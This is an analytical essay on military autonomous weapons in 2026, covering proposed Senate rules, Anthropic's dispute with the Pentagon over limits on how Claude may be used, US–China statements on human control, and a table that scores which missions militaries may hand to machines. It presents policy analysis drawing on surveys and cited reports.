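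The rule about intervention could matter more. A Harpy has no operator who can call it off, and a jammed drone may not have one either. The law would be much stricter than Directive 3000.09 if it required a person to be able to end every attack, but it would change little if a timer that ends the search were enough. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also see important gaps in the Senate's protections for civilians. Congress had enacted none of these provisions by 5 December.

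### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, accepted much military work. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on the first day of the Iran war. But Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

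That conflicted with the AI strategy Hegseth had issued in a January memorandum (Department of War, 2026), which called for contracts allowing "any lawful use". The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military contracts.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might be important for defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to enforce that limit.

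The courts have reached different results under different laws:

- In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

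The Pentagon reasonably argues that an army should not depend on software whose maker might restrict it during a war, but this does not show that the software can choose targets safely. The dispute may have little direct effect on drones, since those that recognise targets in Ukraine seem to rely on small image-recognition programs that anyone can download. Its main effect is probably on other suppliers, who now know that they can lose government business by insisting on limits.

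### What Trump and Xi said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement.

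Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing.

Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, "involved" could mean very different levels of control. Commander Reyes was involved when she signed her order on Monday, and Lind would be involved if he approved each attack on Wednesday. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because a software change can remove the operator without changing how a drone looks. The statements show that both governments see some benefit in endorsing human control, but are weak evidence of how either will configure its weapons.

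### Reasons for more autonomy

Commanders who want more autonomous systems usually mention jamming, numbers, cost, the safety of their own troops and fear of rivals. Several of these are reasons to take people out of the vehicle, which remote control already does. A drone boat with a distant pilot can sink without killing a crew. If an enemy fires a $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone, the enemy spends more than the drone is worth whether a person or a program is steering it.

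Jamming is a better reason to take people out of the decision, since a pilot who has lost the link to a drone cannot approve anything. Large numbers of drones can have the same effect. If the Pentagon spent a tenth of the $54.6 billion on drones at $50,000 each, it would have about 109,000. With 5% of them in the air at once, people would have to supervise about 5,460.

If each operator can handle 11 drones, the earlier estimate for simple steering, about 500 operators would have to be on duty. If each can handle only two, the estimate for frequent reviews of proposed attacks, the number on duty rises to 2,730, or about 8,200 people for three shifts a day. A force that buys drones faster than it trains operators will face pressure to reduce how much operators review, even if no general decides in favour of autonomous weapons.

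Fear of rivals adds to the pressure for autonomy even when evidence of their abilities is weak. A planner who suspects that Chinese drones can attack despite jamming has a reason to want the same ability, whether or not the suspicion is right. But this reason should not carry over to every mission, because a rival's autonomous drones do not shorten the time available to intercept a smuggling boat, for example.

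### Reasons for less

Officers also have selfish reasons to be careful, such as the risk of friendly fire. When the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval in 2003, the pilots at risk were its own.

Unpredictability is harder to fix. In the Modern War Institute collection, Jules Hurst explains that recognition software works reliably only in conditions similar to those it was trained in, and that an algorithm lacks the wider understanding needed to detect a mistake and stop. A program driving a car may keep going after hitting a pedestrian, when a human driver would brake.

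Testing can reduce this uncertainty, but it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon chooses the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, engineers need about 3,000 trials without an error. A weapon with exactly that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). After a major change to the software or the surroundings, engineers would have to repeat much of the testing.

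This is in tension with Hegseth's wish to change weapons quickly. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Commanders may also worry about blame. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon can face an inquiry over a target she never saw, while the organisation benefits from needing fewer staff.

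Allies can object too, as Senator Gallego warned. In one precedent, the United States removed the anti-personnel mines it had stored in Norway after Norway joined the Ottawa treaty.

Finally, a commander may lose the ability to call off an attack. Suppose 1,000 armed drones are in the air when two governments agree to a ceasefire, and jamming has cut off 10% of them. Unless their designers set them to stop searching when the link fails, those 100 drones will keep looking for targets until they run out of fuel. Generals who want to control when a war pauses have good reason to dislike that.

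### What officers have told researchers

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people for senior command. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he calls the relationship between troops and AI an "uneasy partnership". The officers tended to trust a hypothetical AI system more when people oversaw it. Some were also willing to support systems they did not fully trust, so a lack of trust may not prevent adoption.

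Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), surveyed about 450 Americans who direct air attacks from the ground. Respondents generally preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly troops were under fire. This suggests that soldiers who would suffer from a mistake want someone in the aircraft who can share their sense of danger. Humans piloted the drones remotely, so the preference was not about autonomous targeting.

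Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed several hundred Australian officer cadets for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The cadets considered reduced danger to their own side an important benefit, but many were reluctant to serve alongside robots that could kill without human control.

These surveys cover two allied countries, mostly in peacetime, and few respondents had used the weapons they were asked about. A Ukrainian pilot who loses most of his drones to jamming might answer differently. But the results fit the friendly-fire record and suggest that officers will accept autonomy more readily when their own troops are far from the target.

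### Six missions

The table scores six missions from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria: how little time there is, how few civilians there are, how easy the target is to recognise, and how easy a mistake is to reverse. A higher score means a stronger case for letting a machine act without a person's approval. The scores are rough judgements, and several could reasonably move by a point.

| Mission | Time | Civilians | Recognition | Reversibility | Total | Acceptance |
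|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Already common |
| Strikes on air-defence radars | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Likely in a major war |
| Mines against submarines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Likely in a major war |
| Cues for boarding at sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Likely |
| Road interdiction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Contested |
| Attacks on people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unlikely |

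The totals are misleading for alerting a boarding crew, which scores the same as bombing a road even though navies have good reason to accept it. A false alert delays an innocent crew for part of a day, and an officer still decides whether to board. Reversibility should therefore come first, because the other scores matter much less when a mistake is easy to correct.

Missile defence scores highest, but only where the surroundings are simple. A Patriot battery on land operates among friendly aircraft and airliners, so it would score a point lower on both the civilian and recognition criteria. Navies can also switch a gun to automatic for just a few minutes, which makes its autonomy easier to accept than autonomy on a patrol lasting days.

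Radars are suitable targets for autonomous weapons because their signals are distinctive and often brief. The United States never deployed an equivalent of Harpy, but a war against an enemy with strong air defences and jamming would give it more reason to deploy one.

Mines that attack only submarines avoid most civilian traffic, although they may have difficulty identifying a submarine's nationality. Hurst considers a harder case, a mine that distinguishes warships from civilian vessels. He thinks many countries would use it only if its error rate were extremely low, and that this rate is hard to predict in all circumstances. Military acceptance of autonomous mines would therefore go from likely to contested if they also attacked surface ships.

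The argument will probably be fiercest over road interdiction. Jamming and a shortage of pilots both favour autonomy, but refugees, farmers and ambulances use the same roads as armies. Commanders may broaden approvals instead of removing them. An officer who now approves a strike on one lorry might later approve strikes on a convoy, then on every military lorry on a closed stretch of road for 20 minutes, then on every military lorry there until evening. Each step looks small, but once the officer approves a type of vehicle instead of particular vehicles, the weapon is autonomous.

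Militaries are least likely to accept autonomy in attacks on people, because the machine has to recognise surrender, injury and civilian status, often from a few pixels. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban such autonomous attacks, and the Pentagon requires a senior review. Many governments would also find them the hardest use of autonomy to defend in public.

### Where the ranking fails

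The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia does not fit this ranking well. Its target was a propane tank, which does not move, so there was no hurry. The tank stood at a gas station in a city, where a mistake could kill people. The mission would score only about 1, for a target that is moderately easy to recognise, yet investigators believe Russia sent a drone with no operator.

Jamming explains part of this, since jamming a data link can't stop a drone that doesn't use one. But adding a fifth column for jamming would not fix the ranking, because it would also raise the score of radar strikes. More importantly, the ranking leaves out the consequences a government faces for killing civilians. Where those consequences are minor, the columns for civilians and recognition matter much less. The ranking therefore predicts the choices of governments that worry about courts, allies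 and voters better than it predicts Russia's. One attack with an experimental drone also does not show that Russia has accepted such missions as routine.

Landmines are a second counterexample, and they involve democracies. Anti-personnel mines attack people, cannot recognise surrender and do not allow for mistakes, but armies have used them for more than a century. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the Ottawa treaty because they feared invasion. For the same reason, they might accept autonomous weapons that target soldiers in a closed border strip, provided they could keep civilians out.
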